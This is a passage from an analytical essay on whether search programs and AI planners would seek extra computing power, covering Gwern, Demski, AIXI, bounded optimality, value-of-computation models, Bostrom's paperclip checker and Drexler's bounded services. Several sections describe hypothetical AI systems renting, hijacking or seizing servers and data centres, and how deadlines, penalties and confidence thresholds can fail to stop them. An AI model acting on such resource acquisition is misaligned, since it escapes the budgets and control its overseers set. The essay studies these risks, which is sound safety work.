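If the score is the total number of steps, Clever wins. Grabber uses the same method, so it needs the same 4 × 10¹⁴ steps plus the steps it used to obtain computers. It would still lose with a million extra computers, because spreading the steps over more machines doesn't reduce their number.

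But Grabber wins again if the formula counts only the steps taken on the original computer. Grabber does a hundredth of the calculation there, or 4 × 10¹² steps, and a day spent obtaining hardware adds at most about 9 × 10¹³. The total is far less than Clever's 4 × 10¹⁴. A safer formula counts the steps a program would take on an imaginary standard machine with no connection to anything, where Grabber would wait forever for the extra computers.

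*Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* describes a design close to this. An optimiser rewrites its own code and keeps a change if the new version scores higher, where the score is roughly average performance on sample problems minus a penalty for program length. The evaluation function limits the number of steps, so a version that obtained a faster computer would finish its steps sooner but would not get more of them.

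It also matters how the optimiser compares subprograms. Skalse pointed out that an AI may contain an optimisation algorithm that has no access to the rest of the system's knowledge of the world. The commenter replied that the inner program could use its hardware as makeshift sensors and build up its own knowledge. But an optimiser that chooses by prediction would have to foresee this before running the program. If it ran and timed each subprogram, Grabber could win even if nobody and nothing had predicted how.

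### What turns a solver into an agent

To start acting on the world in this way, a solver needs a model of how its options affect the world, a score that depends on those effects, and outputs that reach the world without a person's approval. Trial and error can replace the model, as it does for the corridor robot and for an optimiser that times its subprograms.

The bakery solver has no model of the world, no score that depends on the world, and no outputs that act on it. The optimiser that counts steps on an imaginary machine may have a full model of the world, but its score doesn't depend on the world. Karnofsky's planner has both the model and the score, and lacks only the outputs.

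A stronger search doesn't supply any of the missing parts. It finds higher-scoring options among those it can consider, by whatever score it has. So Skalse's objection to Bostrom's passage holds for solvers in general. But the objection is less reassuring about the systems people most want, because any system that plans cures or businesses will need a model of the world and a score that depends on it. The safety of those systems depends mostly on where their outputs go, including the outputs that manage the search.

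Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019) helps with that last kind of output. A selection process can try many options, get feedback on each and keep only the final choice. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly builds a candidate and tests it. A control process gets only one path through the world, so every decision along the way counts. His example is a heat-seeking missile. The bakery solver only selects, and the corridor robot, once trained, only controls. A commenter on Skalse's post thought Demski's distinction was pretty much the same as Skalse's.

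A controller can also contain a search. A chess program controls a real game, where it can't take moves back, but it picks each move by searching through many imagined continuations. Demski notes that this is the best way we know to build very powerful controllers. The search is only as good as the program's model of the game, while the controller's success depends on what happens in the real game.

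Control can also be nested inside search. A clever search has to select which option to test next, and each test uses up processing power, so these selections form a control process aimed at finding a good answer quickly. Some algorithms build a model of how scores vary across the options and use it to plan their next tests.

This is the closest ordinary search comes to Bostrom's self-managing software. The solver contains a controller whose goal is to find the answer quickly, and extra hardware would help with that. But the controller only decides the order of the tests. Demski did not claim that his distinction was exact, and ended by saying he was still somewhat confused about it.

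### Why people may build agents anyway

The writer Gwern accepts that people could build tools, but argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that they will prefer agents because agents work better. Part of the argument is commercial. If a human check takes up half the time of every decision in a trading system, even an infinitely fast program can only double the system's speed unless the check is removed. People can also introduce errors. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of programs, the humans at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, wins increasingly came from exploiting human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

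Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find the point on a line where the labels change from "no" to "yes", to within a thousandth of the line's length. With randomly chosen points, it needs on the order of a thousand labels. If it can choose each point, it can halve the remaining interval every time and needs only about ten labels. The Go program AlphaGo started by learning to predict human moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

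Gwern also gives a proof, described in the essay as trivial, that an agent can do at least as well as any tool. The agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, and it can do better where other actions help. Gwern says this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and doesn't show how large the difference is. Gwern's reading list includes Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argues that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

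Many of the "actions" in Gwern's examples also stay inside the computer. A network may choose which part of an image to examine or how long to keep computing. These are control processes in Demski's sense, but they need no access to the outside world and can run on a fixed computing budget. Gwern's argument is stronger for systems that gather their own data or run their own experiments, because they do need that access.

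Gwern disputes even Karnofsky's favourite example of a tool, Google Maps. Drivers follow its directions and change the traffic, and Google presumably runs constant tests on users to increase usage and gets feedback on the results. Gwern suggests that Google Maps has become a "secret agent" with a hidden reward. This fairly describes the whole loop of company, software and drivers, but the route search inside that loop is still a solver that people connected to the rest.

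The same is true of Gwern's main argument, which is that agents are more profitable and perform better. If a strong enough search turned into an agent by itself, it wouldn't matter whether agents were more profitable. Gwern also repeats Bostrom's worry that a tool's internal planning could become dangerous, but the main argument doesn't depend on it. On that argument, a solver can remain a solver, but people will give it the ability to act because they gain by doing so. Karnofsky had already heard a version of this from people who expected a race for power. He replied that the right precaution would then be security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

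## The case that limited hardware forces search to be pruned

Karnofsky and Skalse doubted that a search would act on the world. A different objection is that no real search could find the plans in the catastrophe story in the first place. The story treats the searcher as if it considered every possible option, so that taking over the Earth's computers is bound to be among them. But a physical machine can examine only a vanishing share of the options in any hard problem. Written out, the argument runs:

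1. A general problem-solver has far more options than any computer could examine.
2. Its designers therefore have to restrict what it searches.
3. They will restrict it to options that look relevant to the task.
4. Seizing data centres does not look relevant to proving a theorem or planning a route.

So the search never generates a plan for seizing data centres, however well that plan would have scored.

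Simple arithmetic supports the first premise. The second is more doubtful, because a system can also learn or choose what to leave out.

### A search over every program

The clearest example of a search that leaves nothing out is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. AIXI takes an action, receives an observation and a numerical reward, then takes the next action. It starts out knowing nothing about its environment, so it considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. Roughly:

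chosen action = argmax over *a* of Σ 2^(−length of *q*) × R(*q*, *a*)

Here *q* ranges over all programs that fit everything AIXI has observed so far, and R(*q*, *a*) is the total future reward if *q* is right and AIXI takes action *a* now, then keeps following the same rule. Shorter programs get more weight, so a 100-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 110-bit one.

No computer can run AIXI. It would have to consider infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without producing any output, and no general method can identify which ones.

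Hutter therefore defined a bounded version, AIXItl, which ignores programs longer than *l* bits and programs that need more than *t* steps per action. Each remaining program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward. AIXItl uses only programs proven never to overestimate the reward, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Choosing each action takes time of order *t* × 2^*l*.

A limit of 1,000 bits is modest, about 125 characters of text. But it allows about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, programs, so choosing a single action would take about 10³⁰¹ steps even if each program needed only one. Lloyd's total of about 10¹²⁰ operations for the history of the universe would be enough only for a limit of about 399 bits, or 50 characters.

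Each extra bit doubles the work, so hardware 10³⁰ times as powerful would raise the limit by only about 100 bits, or twelve characters. An agent that searched this way would gain almost nothing from computronium.

### The dispute under "Siren worlds"

Stuart Armstrong's 2014 essay *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* warns that a strong search through possible futures may pick one that only looks good. In the comments, readers argued at length about whether limited hardware forces search to be pruned. One of the first commenters objected that nobody has the computing power to simulate whole universes, or even one Earth, and asked how anyone could be seduced by "a siren that can't sing to me". The reply was that an AI might simulate only the consequences of its own choice and show them to people for approval.

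One commenter wrote that Google Maps will never turn the solar system into computronium to find a shorter way home from a pub crawl, but that AIXI would, because AIXI is an entirely different algorithm. Somebody also claimed that a weak but general AI was already available to download, and that making it superhuman only required adding "an entire planet's worth of computing power".

The program was MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that can play simple games such as a version of Pac-Man. A sceptic told its defender to work out how many galaxies' worth of computing power it would need. Another comment counted the options such an agent would face in more useful tasks. There are 27^1000 possible texts of a thousand letters and spaces, or about 10¹⁴³¹. One second of sound from an ordinary sound card has 2^705,600 possibilities, a number with more than 212,000 digits.

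One person jokingly offered to write a program that would resurrect everyone who had ever died. It would be a `for` loop over every possible brain, and would need only enough computing power. The joke makes a fair objection, because a loop over all candidates makes almost no progress towards finding an answer, even though it defines what counts as one.

The user private_messaging made the hardware argument most directly. Another user, eli_sennesh, had asked in exasperation whether someone had to run MC-AIXI on a university server, with access to the whole machine, to convince people that it would misbehave. private_messaging answered that practical software has to give up on trying "absolutely anything", and that the programmer then specifies what the AI thinks about and how. private_messaging considered an uncontrollable AI that is easy to describe "too slow by a ridiculous factor" in practice.

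One respondent agreed that practical software, where the designer specifies a method as well as a goal, avoids the danger entirely, but classed all such software as narrow AI. On this view, the danger comes from general systems, which would have to find their own methods.

A defender of AIXI's relevance also asked how human brains could work if intelligence required converting galaxies to computronium. The defender expected researchers to find more efficient methods that would eventually run on a large but ordinary server farm. The sceptics replied that nobody doubted AI was possible, but they thought the defenders were treating efficiency, the hard part, as a detail. One compared them to people who worry about twenty-foot robots throwing nuclear hand grenades and think that making a nuclear weapon small enough to throw is just a matter of "efficiency".

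The brain is good evidence that general intelligence doesn't need impossible hardware. But it doesn't weigh every computable hypothesis, so we can't assume that an efficient AI would behave like AIXI.

In a comment, nshepperd, who had implemented MC-AIXI, suspected that even a planet's worth of computing power would be too little for it. Its predictor relies mostly on the latest observations, so it can barely connect events separated by a lot of noise. Its planner tries to consider every action at least once, which is infeasible when there are very many. nshepperd regarded both as technical problems that an academic might solve, for example by grouping small actions into larger units. The program might then go from winning at Pac-Man to winning at robot combat on an ordinary laptop, and at about that level it could start to hurt people.

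Grouping actions is a form of pruning, since it removes most of the possible sequences of small actions. MC-AIXI already prunes in other ways, although people in the thread cited it as a program that tries anything. Its predictor combines only models from a limited family chosen by its designers, and those models look only at recent history. It uses randomness mainly to explore sequences of actions, though private_messaging described it as trying random programs.

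### What more hardware buys

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking ahead *d* half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player) without pruning means examining about 35^*d* positions. For ten half-moves, that is 2.8 × 10¹⁵ positions.

Suppose the hardware becomes 10³⁰ times as powerful. The Sun's mass is about 2 × 10³⁰ kilograms, so this is roughly what you would get by starting with a two-kilogram laptop and turning the Sun into laptops. The extra depth is log(10³⁰) / log(35), or 30 / 1.544, which is about 19 half-moves. (Computronium would beat laptops kilogram for kilogram, but every further factor of a thousand adds only two half-moves.)

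Alpha–beta pruning lets a chess program look further ahead on the same hardware, and at any given depth it finds a move as good as exhaustive search would. Suppose a program playing White has worked out that move A leads to an even position. It looks at move B and finds that Black's first reply wins the queen. B is already worse than A, so the program can skip Black's other 34 replies. In the ideal case, a search of ten half-moves examines about 105 million final positions instead of 2.8 × 10¹⁵. Each further half-move multiplies the work by about 5.9, the square root of 35, so 10³⁰ times more hardware adds about 39 half-moves.

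To reach the ideal case, the program has to look at the strongest moves first. If it started with the weakest moves, alpha–beta would save nothing. Programmers therefore give the program rules of thumb for guessing which moves are strong, such as trying captures early.

A program can also use its guesses to drop moves completely. If it keeps only the two most promising moves in each position, the same increase in hardware adds about 100 half-moves:

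| Method | Each half-move multiplies the work by | Half-moves added by 10³⁰ times more hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 35 | 19 |
| Ideal alpha–beta | 5.9 | 39 |
| Three most promising moves only | 3 | 63 |
| Two most promising moves only | 2 | 100 |

The last two methods can miss the best move, so the extra depth helps only if the guesses are good. If they are, a program can beat a rival that examines far more positions. DeepMind's AlphaZero used a neural network that had learned which moves were worth examining, and it beat the leading chess program, Stockfish, while examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million.

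In 1962, the mathematician and biophysicist Bremermann concluded that problems with vast numbers of possibilities would need tricks and ingenuity, because the quantity of processing alone would not solve them. According to the blog draft *Transcomputational Problems*, a computer the size of the Earth, running for as long as the Earth has existed, could process about 10⁹³ bits under Bremermann's limit. Even if each chess position took only one bit, an exhaustive search could look only 60 half-moves ahead, and many games last longer.

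Tricks can enormously shorten a search. The same draft retells a story by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak about his first program, which was meant to move a knight around a chessboard so that it visited every square once. The program tried every knight move at each step, and just before running it he realised that it would take about 10²⁵ years. A nineteenth-century rule for this puzzle is to move to the square with the fewest onward moves. It usually finds a complete tour in 63 moves without backtracking.

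Larry Stockmeyer proved that any circuit able to decide every formula in a certain class, each short enough to fit in eight lines of text, must contain more logic gates than the observable universe has atoms. *Transcomputational Problems* points out that a small program might still solve every such formula that anyone could actually produce, since the proof only rules out small circuits that decide all of them.

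The chess figures partly weaken the original story. A machine that searched exhaustively would gain little from using the solar system as hardware, because a few more half-moves or bits would rarely change its answer. But the figures also show that strong searches are nearly always heavily pruned, and a well-pruned search can gain much more from extra hardware.

### Gwern's reply

Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* answers people who think that hard problems will keep AI weak. One of them, the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, supposed that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.4 (√2) times as intelligent as the team. That mind would be 70 percent as intelligent as the AI, so progress would fizzle out.

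Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself to get a new AI that is just as intelligent. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computation. If each improvement takes more computation than the last, an AI with more hardware can still make the next one.

Gwern argues more generally that results about hard problems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while most users need a good answer to an ordinary case. The essay cites planning problems that programs translate into true-or-false variables and give to a SAT solver. In one, a planner had to schedule satellites with 989,250 possible actions. The translation had nearly 20 million variables, so the number of ways to set them has about six million digits. The planner found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never undid a choice.

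This is strong evidence that a huge number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard. (It is also a best case, since other problems of the same size can defeat the same planner.)

Gwern also argues that a powerful agent can always resort to brute force, and that thousands or millions of times more hardware can overcome steep computing requirements. How much the extra hardware helps depends on the method. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a million times more hardware can handle a problem a thousand times as large. In an exhaustive search of chess moves, the same increase lets the program look about four half-moves further ahead. Gwern is right about methods that already prune well, but extra hardware does little for the kind of search the hardware critics had in mind.

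Gwern also argues that a small advantage can have large effects. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, had peaked at 2882. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of about 94 percent per game, from which Gwern calculates that it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches. The exact figure is unreliable because he treats 94 percent as the chance of winning each game, while the formula counts a draw as half a win. Still, slightly better choices at every move add up to near-certain victory over a match.

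All this counts against the claim that limited hardware will keep AI weak. But the critique in the "Siren worlds" thread is that a practical AI would never consider the dangerous plans. The satellite planner was very good at its job, and every one of its 989,250 actions came from a problem description written by people.

### More computation at answer time

Language models are a newer example of pruned search. They generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of a thousand tokens. A model writes one of them, or perhaps a few hundred. Nearly all the rest are gibberish, which the model almost never produces after training.

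More computation can still help a great deal after that. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky, Ehrlich and colleagues (2024) let a language model make repeated attempts to fix real software bugs. The model fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt at each, and 56 percent were fixed by at least one of 250 attempts. In an exhaustive chess search, 250 times more computation would let the program look one or two half-moves further ahead.

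The gains were still far from proportional. If each attempt had a 15.9 percent chance of fixing any given bug, 250 attempts would have fixed practically all of them. But the model almost never generated a working fix for some bugs, and more attempts of the same kind help very little with those. The result also depends on having tests that can identify a working fix among the attempts.

Another way to use computation is to let a model reason for longer before it answers. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) did this by adding the word "Wait" whenever their model was about to stop. Its score on a difficult 30-question mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 percent, which is two more correct answers.

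Longer reasoning can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele, Chen and colleagues (2025) built tasks where this happens. In one kind, models had to say how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, but the text included an irrelevant probability about the variety of the fruit. Some models answered such questions less accurately the longer they reasoned, because they tried to use that detail.

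Extra computation helps most when the model already generates promising candidates and something reliable can check them. Neither condition requires the designers to list the candidates in advance, so the hardware critique's second premise describes language models poorly.

### Who decides what the search leaves out

The critique is strongest when the designer fixes the set of candidates. Concorde considers only tours and a chess program only legal moves, so neither can produce a plan to seize hardware. But that would be just as true on a computer with unlimited power, so limited hardware isn't what rules out such plans.

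Yudkowsky's point about A* also applies here. Limited hardware forces a search to leave out most options, but it doesn't make the remaining ones safe.

Pruning supports the critique much less when the system learns what to leave out. Training on results makes a system more likely to propose whatever scored well before, including options its designers never thought of. Training on human text also brings in many plans that nobody chose to include. Suppose a user asks a language model how to finish a large calculation by Friday. Renting more servers is ordinary advice that appears often on the internet, so a model trained on internet text could well include it in its first few suggestions, without an exhaustive search.

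The designers can still train the model to avoid certain suggestions, or block them afterwards. But they have to do this deliberately and it has to work. They can't rely on the number of possible texts being too large to search.

The critique is weakest when the system itself chooses, while running, which options to examine. Such a planner might estimate how much each type of step would help and examine only the most promising types. If it can buy hardware and predicts that doing so would help, it will keep that option and drop others to save time. It could also drop the option by mistake, or because predicting the effects of a purchase would take too long. Limited hardware makes such mistakes more likely, but this offers little protection because the planner could just as easily overlook a harmless plan.

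A limited search is also less likely to find a long plan than a short one. Turning the solar system into computronium would take an immense number of steps, many of which depend on technologies that don't exist, so a limited search is very unlikely to find such a plan in a single search. Renting a server takes an account, a payment and a few commands. A system that searches only a short way ahead could find that plan, then search again with the extra computing power.

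## When a limited searcher gains from more computing power

A system with a fixed computing budget has no option that leads to more computation. If the budget is open, the system can rent a server, but it will do so only if its objective gains more from the extra computation than it loses by paying for it. Renting also competes with everything else the system could do. Every real machine is limited, so that fact alone doesn't show whether a machine's budget is fixed or open.

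### The best program for a given machine

The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that real decision-makers have limited time and ability to deliberate, so theories that assume perfect calculation describe them badly. His work on *bounded rationality* dealt mainly with *satisficing*, which means setting a standard in advance and taking an option that meets it. Someone selling a car who accepts the first offer above £5,000 is satisficing. Russell and Subramanian write in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that this work helps to describe real decision-makers but gives no general method for designing a good one.

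They proposed a standard for designers. A chess program that always finds the perfect move is useless if it takes 10⁵⁰ times too long, since it loses every tournament game on time. So they compare whole programs instead of moves:

best program = argmax over *l* of V(*l*, *M*, *E*)

Here *l* ranges over all the programs that the machine *M* can run, and V is the expected score when *l* runs on *M* in the environment *E*. Russell and Subramanian call the program with the highest V *bounded-optimal*. Slow computation automatically lowers a program's score, because the environment keeps changing while the program computes. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must be the best tournament chess player for that computer, though nobody knows which.

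In a small example from the paper, a machine has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The best program runs the 5-second procedure if the answer is due after 6 seconds, and the 7-second one if it is due after 8. If the deadline could fall at any moment in the next ten seconds, running the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one is worth 0.25 on average, against 0.21 for the 7-second procedure alone. Better organisation can partly replace hardware. In Russell and Subramanian's simulations of a mail-sorting machine, the best sequence of procedures did about 7 percent better than the best single procedure on the same computer.

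The definition fixes the machine but not what the environment contains, so it doesn't guarantee that the program will stay within its budget. If the answer is due after 4 seconds, the machine only has time for the procedure worth 0.2. But if the machine is connected to the internet, it can rent a computer ten times as fast, which runs the 7-second procedure in 0.7 seconds. Sending the data both ways takes another second. The best program for the small machine then sends the problem to the rented computer and passes on an answer worth 0.7, unless the rent takes 0.5 or more off the score.

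*M* is still the same small machine, because the rented computer belongs to *E*. With a deadline of 8 seconds, renting would have gained nothing, since the small machine could have run the best procedure alone. The winning program could be a few lines that always forward the problem, without any reasoning about hardware. It wins because it scores well.

### What another computation is worth

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out in 1991 how a program should decide whether to keep computing. They defined the *value of a computation* as the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for the resources the computation uses. The program should keep running the computation with the highest value until none has a positive value, then act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this rule to language models, where those resources are usually time or energy.

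*Learning to select computations* (2017) uses the example of deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Suppose, with invented figures, that evacuating a city costs £1 million and leaving it to be hit costs £10 million. A city with an 8 percent chance of being hit should not be evacuated, because the expected damage is £800,000. But if a simulation could show for certain whether the tornado would hit, the planner could evacuate only when it would, at an average cost of £80,000. The simulation is worth £720,000, minus the cost of running it. For a city with a one in 10,000 chance of being hit, the same simulation would save only £900 on average, so the planner should skip it if it takes £1,000 worth of time.

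Finding the most valuable computation also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that choosing the best possible sequence of computations is intractable. In many settings, a program that chose perfectly would do worse than one that never tried, because it would use more computation to reach the same answer. Practical programs therefore use shortcuts, such as looking only one computation ahead. A program that strictly followed this shortcut would never rent a server, because renting one doesn't improve any answer until something runs on it.

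*Learning to select computations* assumes that computing has no effects outside the program. That is reasonable for a solver but wrong for many newer systems. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) weighs benefits against drawbacks in the same way for agents that operate a computer through its screen, and it does not treat more computation as a goal in itself. It also notes that some steps these agents take to inform a decision are actions too, since a single tool call can both return information and click buttons. Such an agent could rent a server as just another step before answering.

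### How the price of computation sets the stopping point

A simple model shows how much the price matters. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer 0. Each unit of computation halves the chance of error and costs λ (lambda), measured on the same scale. After *n* units:

score = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ − λ*n*

After *n* units of computation, further computation improves the answer at a rate of ln 2 × 2⁻ⁿ per unit and adds a penalty of λ per unit. The best stopping point is where the two rates are equal, at *n* = log₂(ln 2 / λ).

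If λ, the penalty per unit of computation, is one millionth, the program should stop after about 19 units. The nineteenth unit lowers the chance of error by 1.9 millionths, which is more than the penalty, but the twentieth lowers it by slightly less than one millionth. If λ is 10⁻³⁰, the program should stop after about 99 units, so dividing the penalty by 10²⁴ adds only 80 units. If λ is zero, the program has no reason to stop, because every further unit raises the score slightly. A program with a fixed computing budget would then use all of it and stop.

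The model can also be used to estimate the value of extra hardware. When λ is one millionth, the best achievable score is about 0.99998, so free and unlimited computing could add at most 0.00002. If getting it carried a 1 in 10,000 risk that somebody would switch the system off before it answered, the system would score better without the extra hardware. A machine that can manage only five units still has a 1 in 32 chance of error, or about 3 percent, so it has far more to gain.

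These results depend heavily on the assumption that each unit halves the error. Some problems respond much more slowly:

| What the computation does | Units used at λ = 10⁻⁶ | Units used at λ = 10⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the chance of error with each unit | 19 | 99 |
| Reduces the chance of error to 1/*n* after *n* units | 1,000 | 10¹⁵ |
| Tries one key per unit, out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible keys | 0 | up to 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

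In the last row, finding the right key is worth 1, and a search takes about 6.3 × 10²⁹ attempts on average. If the penalty is 10⁻³⁰ per attempt, the average total is 0.63, so the search is worth starting and continuing until the key is found. If the penalty is one millionth per attempt, it exceeds the expected gain from even the first attempt. A penalty that stops one program after 99 units can therefore let another use an astronomical amount of computation. Nobody knows which row a problem like the Riemann hypothesis belongs in.

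### Whose costs count

A program can't always calculate λ on its own. Russell and Subramanian describe a general-purpose program that runs longer and longer procedures until something interrupts it. In their example, using a machine four times as fast makes up for an unknown deadline. But if the answer loses value at a steady rate as time passes, the program can't determine when to stop unless somebody supplies that rate or a target for the quality of the answer.

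What counts as a cost is therefore a choice. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) uses the cost of delay, and *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* considers the total time an agent takes. If an agent took over a hospital's servers, neither measure would include the harm to patients. Economists call this kind of cost an externality. For example, when a factory dumps waste in a river and kills the fish, its accounts don't include that loss.

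A badly chosen penalty can even encourage a system to take hardware. If λ measures elapsed time, the system can reduce the penalty by using extra computers, as in the earlier example of the program that obtained 99 of them. If λ measures spending from the system's own account, the system can avoid the penalty by hijacking computers instead of renting them. The risk of discovery would discourage hijacking only to the extent that discovery would lower the system's score.

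A commenter under *Superintelligence 12* thought that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. This is a good reason to expect its owners to shut it down, but the bill affects the machine's own choices only if the objective includes the bill or the machine predicts that a shutdown would lower its score. Similarly, harm to other people affects those choices only if the designers include it in the objective or somebody makes it lower the machine's score in some other way.

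### Why a finite goal may not be finished

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives an earlier version of the argument that an agent with a finite goal, such as making 32 paperclips, may never finish checking its work. Each test would help much less than the last, but Bostrom argues that the agent would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for more tests, as long as doing so had no relevant downside and there was no better alternative.

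In the model, this is the case where λ is zero. The argument depends on tests that lead to repairs, as well as on a maximising agent and an open budget. Suppose the agent is 99.9 percent sure that its paperclips are fine. Another test will probably make it slightly more confident but could make it much less confident, and these effects cancel out on average. Testing alone therefore doesn't raise the expected score, which rises only because the agent would replace a faulty paperclip if it found one.

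Bostrom mentions corrective action, and elsewhere in the paper he notes that information has no value if it can never affect a decision. An agent that had run out of wire and could get no more would gain nothing from another test.

Even with plenty of wire, further tests are useful only if they catch new mistakes. If they all use the same faulty camera, the hundredth test will probably miss whatever the first one missed. But an agent that can build a better camera still has a use for more resources.

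A deadline, a penalty on resources and a confidence threshold could each end the checking, but only the penalty directly discourages the agent from acquiring hardware while it checks.

With a deadline, the agent's score might depend on how many good paperclips exist at five o'clock. Nothing it does after five can change the score, so further tests are worthless. Extra machines would still allow more tests before five. A short deadline helps mainly because large investments take time to pay off. "As soon as possible" doesn't work as a deadline because the agent could still check and repair the paperclips after making them.

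A penalty on every unit of resources stops the agent in the model after 99 tests, even if the penalty is only 10⁻³⁰. But the resources are hard to measure. Another commenter under *Superintelligence 12* suggested limiting the energy an AI expends, which would "(somehow)" include all activity under its control. It isn't clear how to count the electricity used by a factory whose owner the AI has persuaded to help.

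With a confidence threshold of 99.9 percent, the agent in the model stops after ten tests. This works if the code ends the run at that threshold. But if the agent's goal is to keep its confidence above 99.9 percent, it has a reason to guard against anything that might lower that confidence. Any plan that reaches the threshold is also acceptable, including one that starts by seizing a data centre. This is a general weakness of satisficing as a safeguard.

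Bostrom writes that an agent may prefer less intelligence if intelligence has drawbacks, so he doesn't claim that more computing power is always worth having. His example is the larva of the sea squirt, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. But he expects resources to become much easier to obtain as technology matures. An agent that could build one self-copying space probe would get the rest with almost no further effort. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use the resources of other star systems to compute better ways of running the planet and to defend it.

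Bostrom limits this prediction to agents that have such technology and no serious rivals, and says that for others, expansion may often take more resources than it is worth. Whether expansion is worthwhile also depends on the goal. With 10²⁴ times as much computation, the paperclip checker can run only 80 more tests. But Bostrom also discusses an agent that calculates digits of π. If every digit is worth the same, that agent has a reason to continue as long as the next digit is worth more than the resources needed to calculate it.

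### Drexler's bounded tasks

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks advanced AI need not have open-ended goals. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes AI as a growing collection of services, such as translating a document or designing a component. Developers normally limit a task's purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects. Self-driving software controls a particular car, usually on particular streets, and Drexler similarly expects a system for studying cancer to run its experiments in particular laboratories.

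Drexler also argues that stronger optimisation makes this kind of system safer, because "the stronger the optimization, the stronger the constraints." Developers pay for a model's size, training time and operation, so optimisation tends to remove anything that adds to these costs without improving the results. A translation system may well benefit from knowing chemistry, history and psychology, because people write about them. But the ability to plan the takeover of a data centre would use up capacity without improving the system's translations.

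This is a reason to expect some abilities to be missing even where nobody prohibits them. Drexler adds that developers can control what enters a system without understanding its inner workings, and a system can't use information or resources that never reach it. He also uses Bostrom's own claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If that is right, a very intelligent system can have a bounded goal, and not every goal makes seizing resources useful.

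Drexler's model also covers AI research. Some services would develop other services, and people would choose what to build. AI could then improve very quickly without any single system rewriting itself.

The argument about optimisation has a gap concerning computing power. Drexler writes that a system's activities will not be "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives", but extra computing power can be highly relevant to those objectives. If developers reward a design service for the quality of its designs and let it obtain its own servers, optimisation will strengthen its ability to obtain them. Drexler can reply that allocated resources are part of the definition of a bounded task. That answers the objection if the allocation is a fixed budget, but then the safety comes from the budget rather than from stronger optimisation.

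People may also want systems for tasks without natural limits. Someone who just wants more money would gain from an agent that earns it in any way it can, with as little supervision as possible. Drexler accepts much of this. He warns that autonomous corporations that maximise profit without constraints could create enormous risks, and he leaves open how many tasks resemble translation. He also grants that people could use AI services to build dangerous agents, but he hopes that by then others will have equally powerful services to defend against them.

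Services that are harmless on their own might also behave badly in combination. Drexler expects developers to notice and avoid such combinations, perhaps with AI tools that look for problems in advance. He considers this easier than controlling an agent that can modify itself. That is plausible, but it relies on developers recognising the danger in time.

Resources might become concentrated without any system trying to acquire them. In an exchange about *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI*, one participant argued that narrow AI would help most with goals that are easy to measure, so people and firms with such goals would control a growing share of resources. The other participant didn't see what would push society as a whole towards those goals. The first replied that no such push is needed, because the more successful people and firms end up with more resources. Such concentration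 would be a serious problem, but a different one from a search that enlarges its own budget.

General-purpose language models fit Drexler's argument about optimisation less well than translation software does, because developers train them for a huge range of tasks and don't strip out what any one task doesn't need. Drexler's later essay *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years* restates his model with language models in mind and treats general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services. A company can still give a language model a fixed amount of computing power for each request. But the model's training probably covered how to rent a server, so the company has to enforce the limit through the accounts and permissions it gives the model.

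## Whether imperfect optimisers still favour power

The stopping model assumed a program that always chooses the best amount of computation. Real systems often miss the best option, so they might also miss the advantages of acquiring more computers. Researchers have proved theorems about how often power is useful, first for agents that choose perfectly and then for agents that don't. Philosophers have since disputed how much these theorems imply about real AI systems.

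### Theorems about perfect agents

Omohundro had argued informally that nearly every goal makes resources useful. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares gave the argument a formal model in 2016, which the philosopher Christian Tarsney describes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). The model divides the world into regions, and an agent decides at each step how to spread its resources among them. Fixed rules determine how each region changes and how many new resources the agent gets. Suppose the agent has no preferences about some region, but spending two units of fuel there brings in five. If it can use the extra three units elsewhere, it does better by exploiting the region than by leaving it alone. But the profit comes from the model's rules, and Tarsney objects that such specific assumptions give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

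The theorems of Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, don't mention resources. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward. They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

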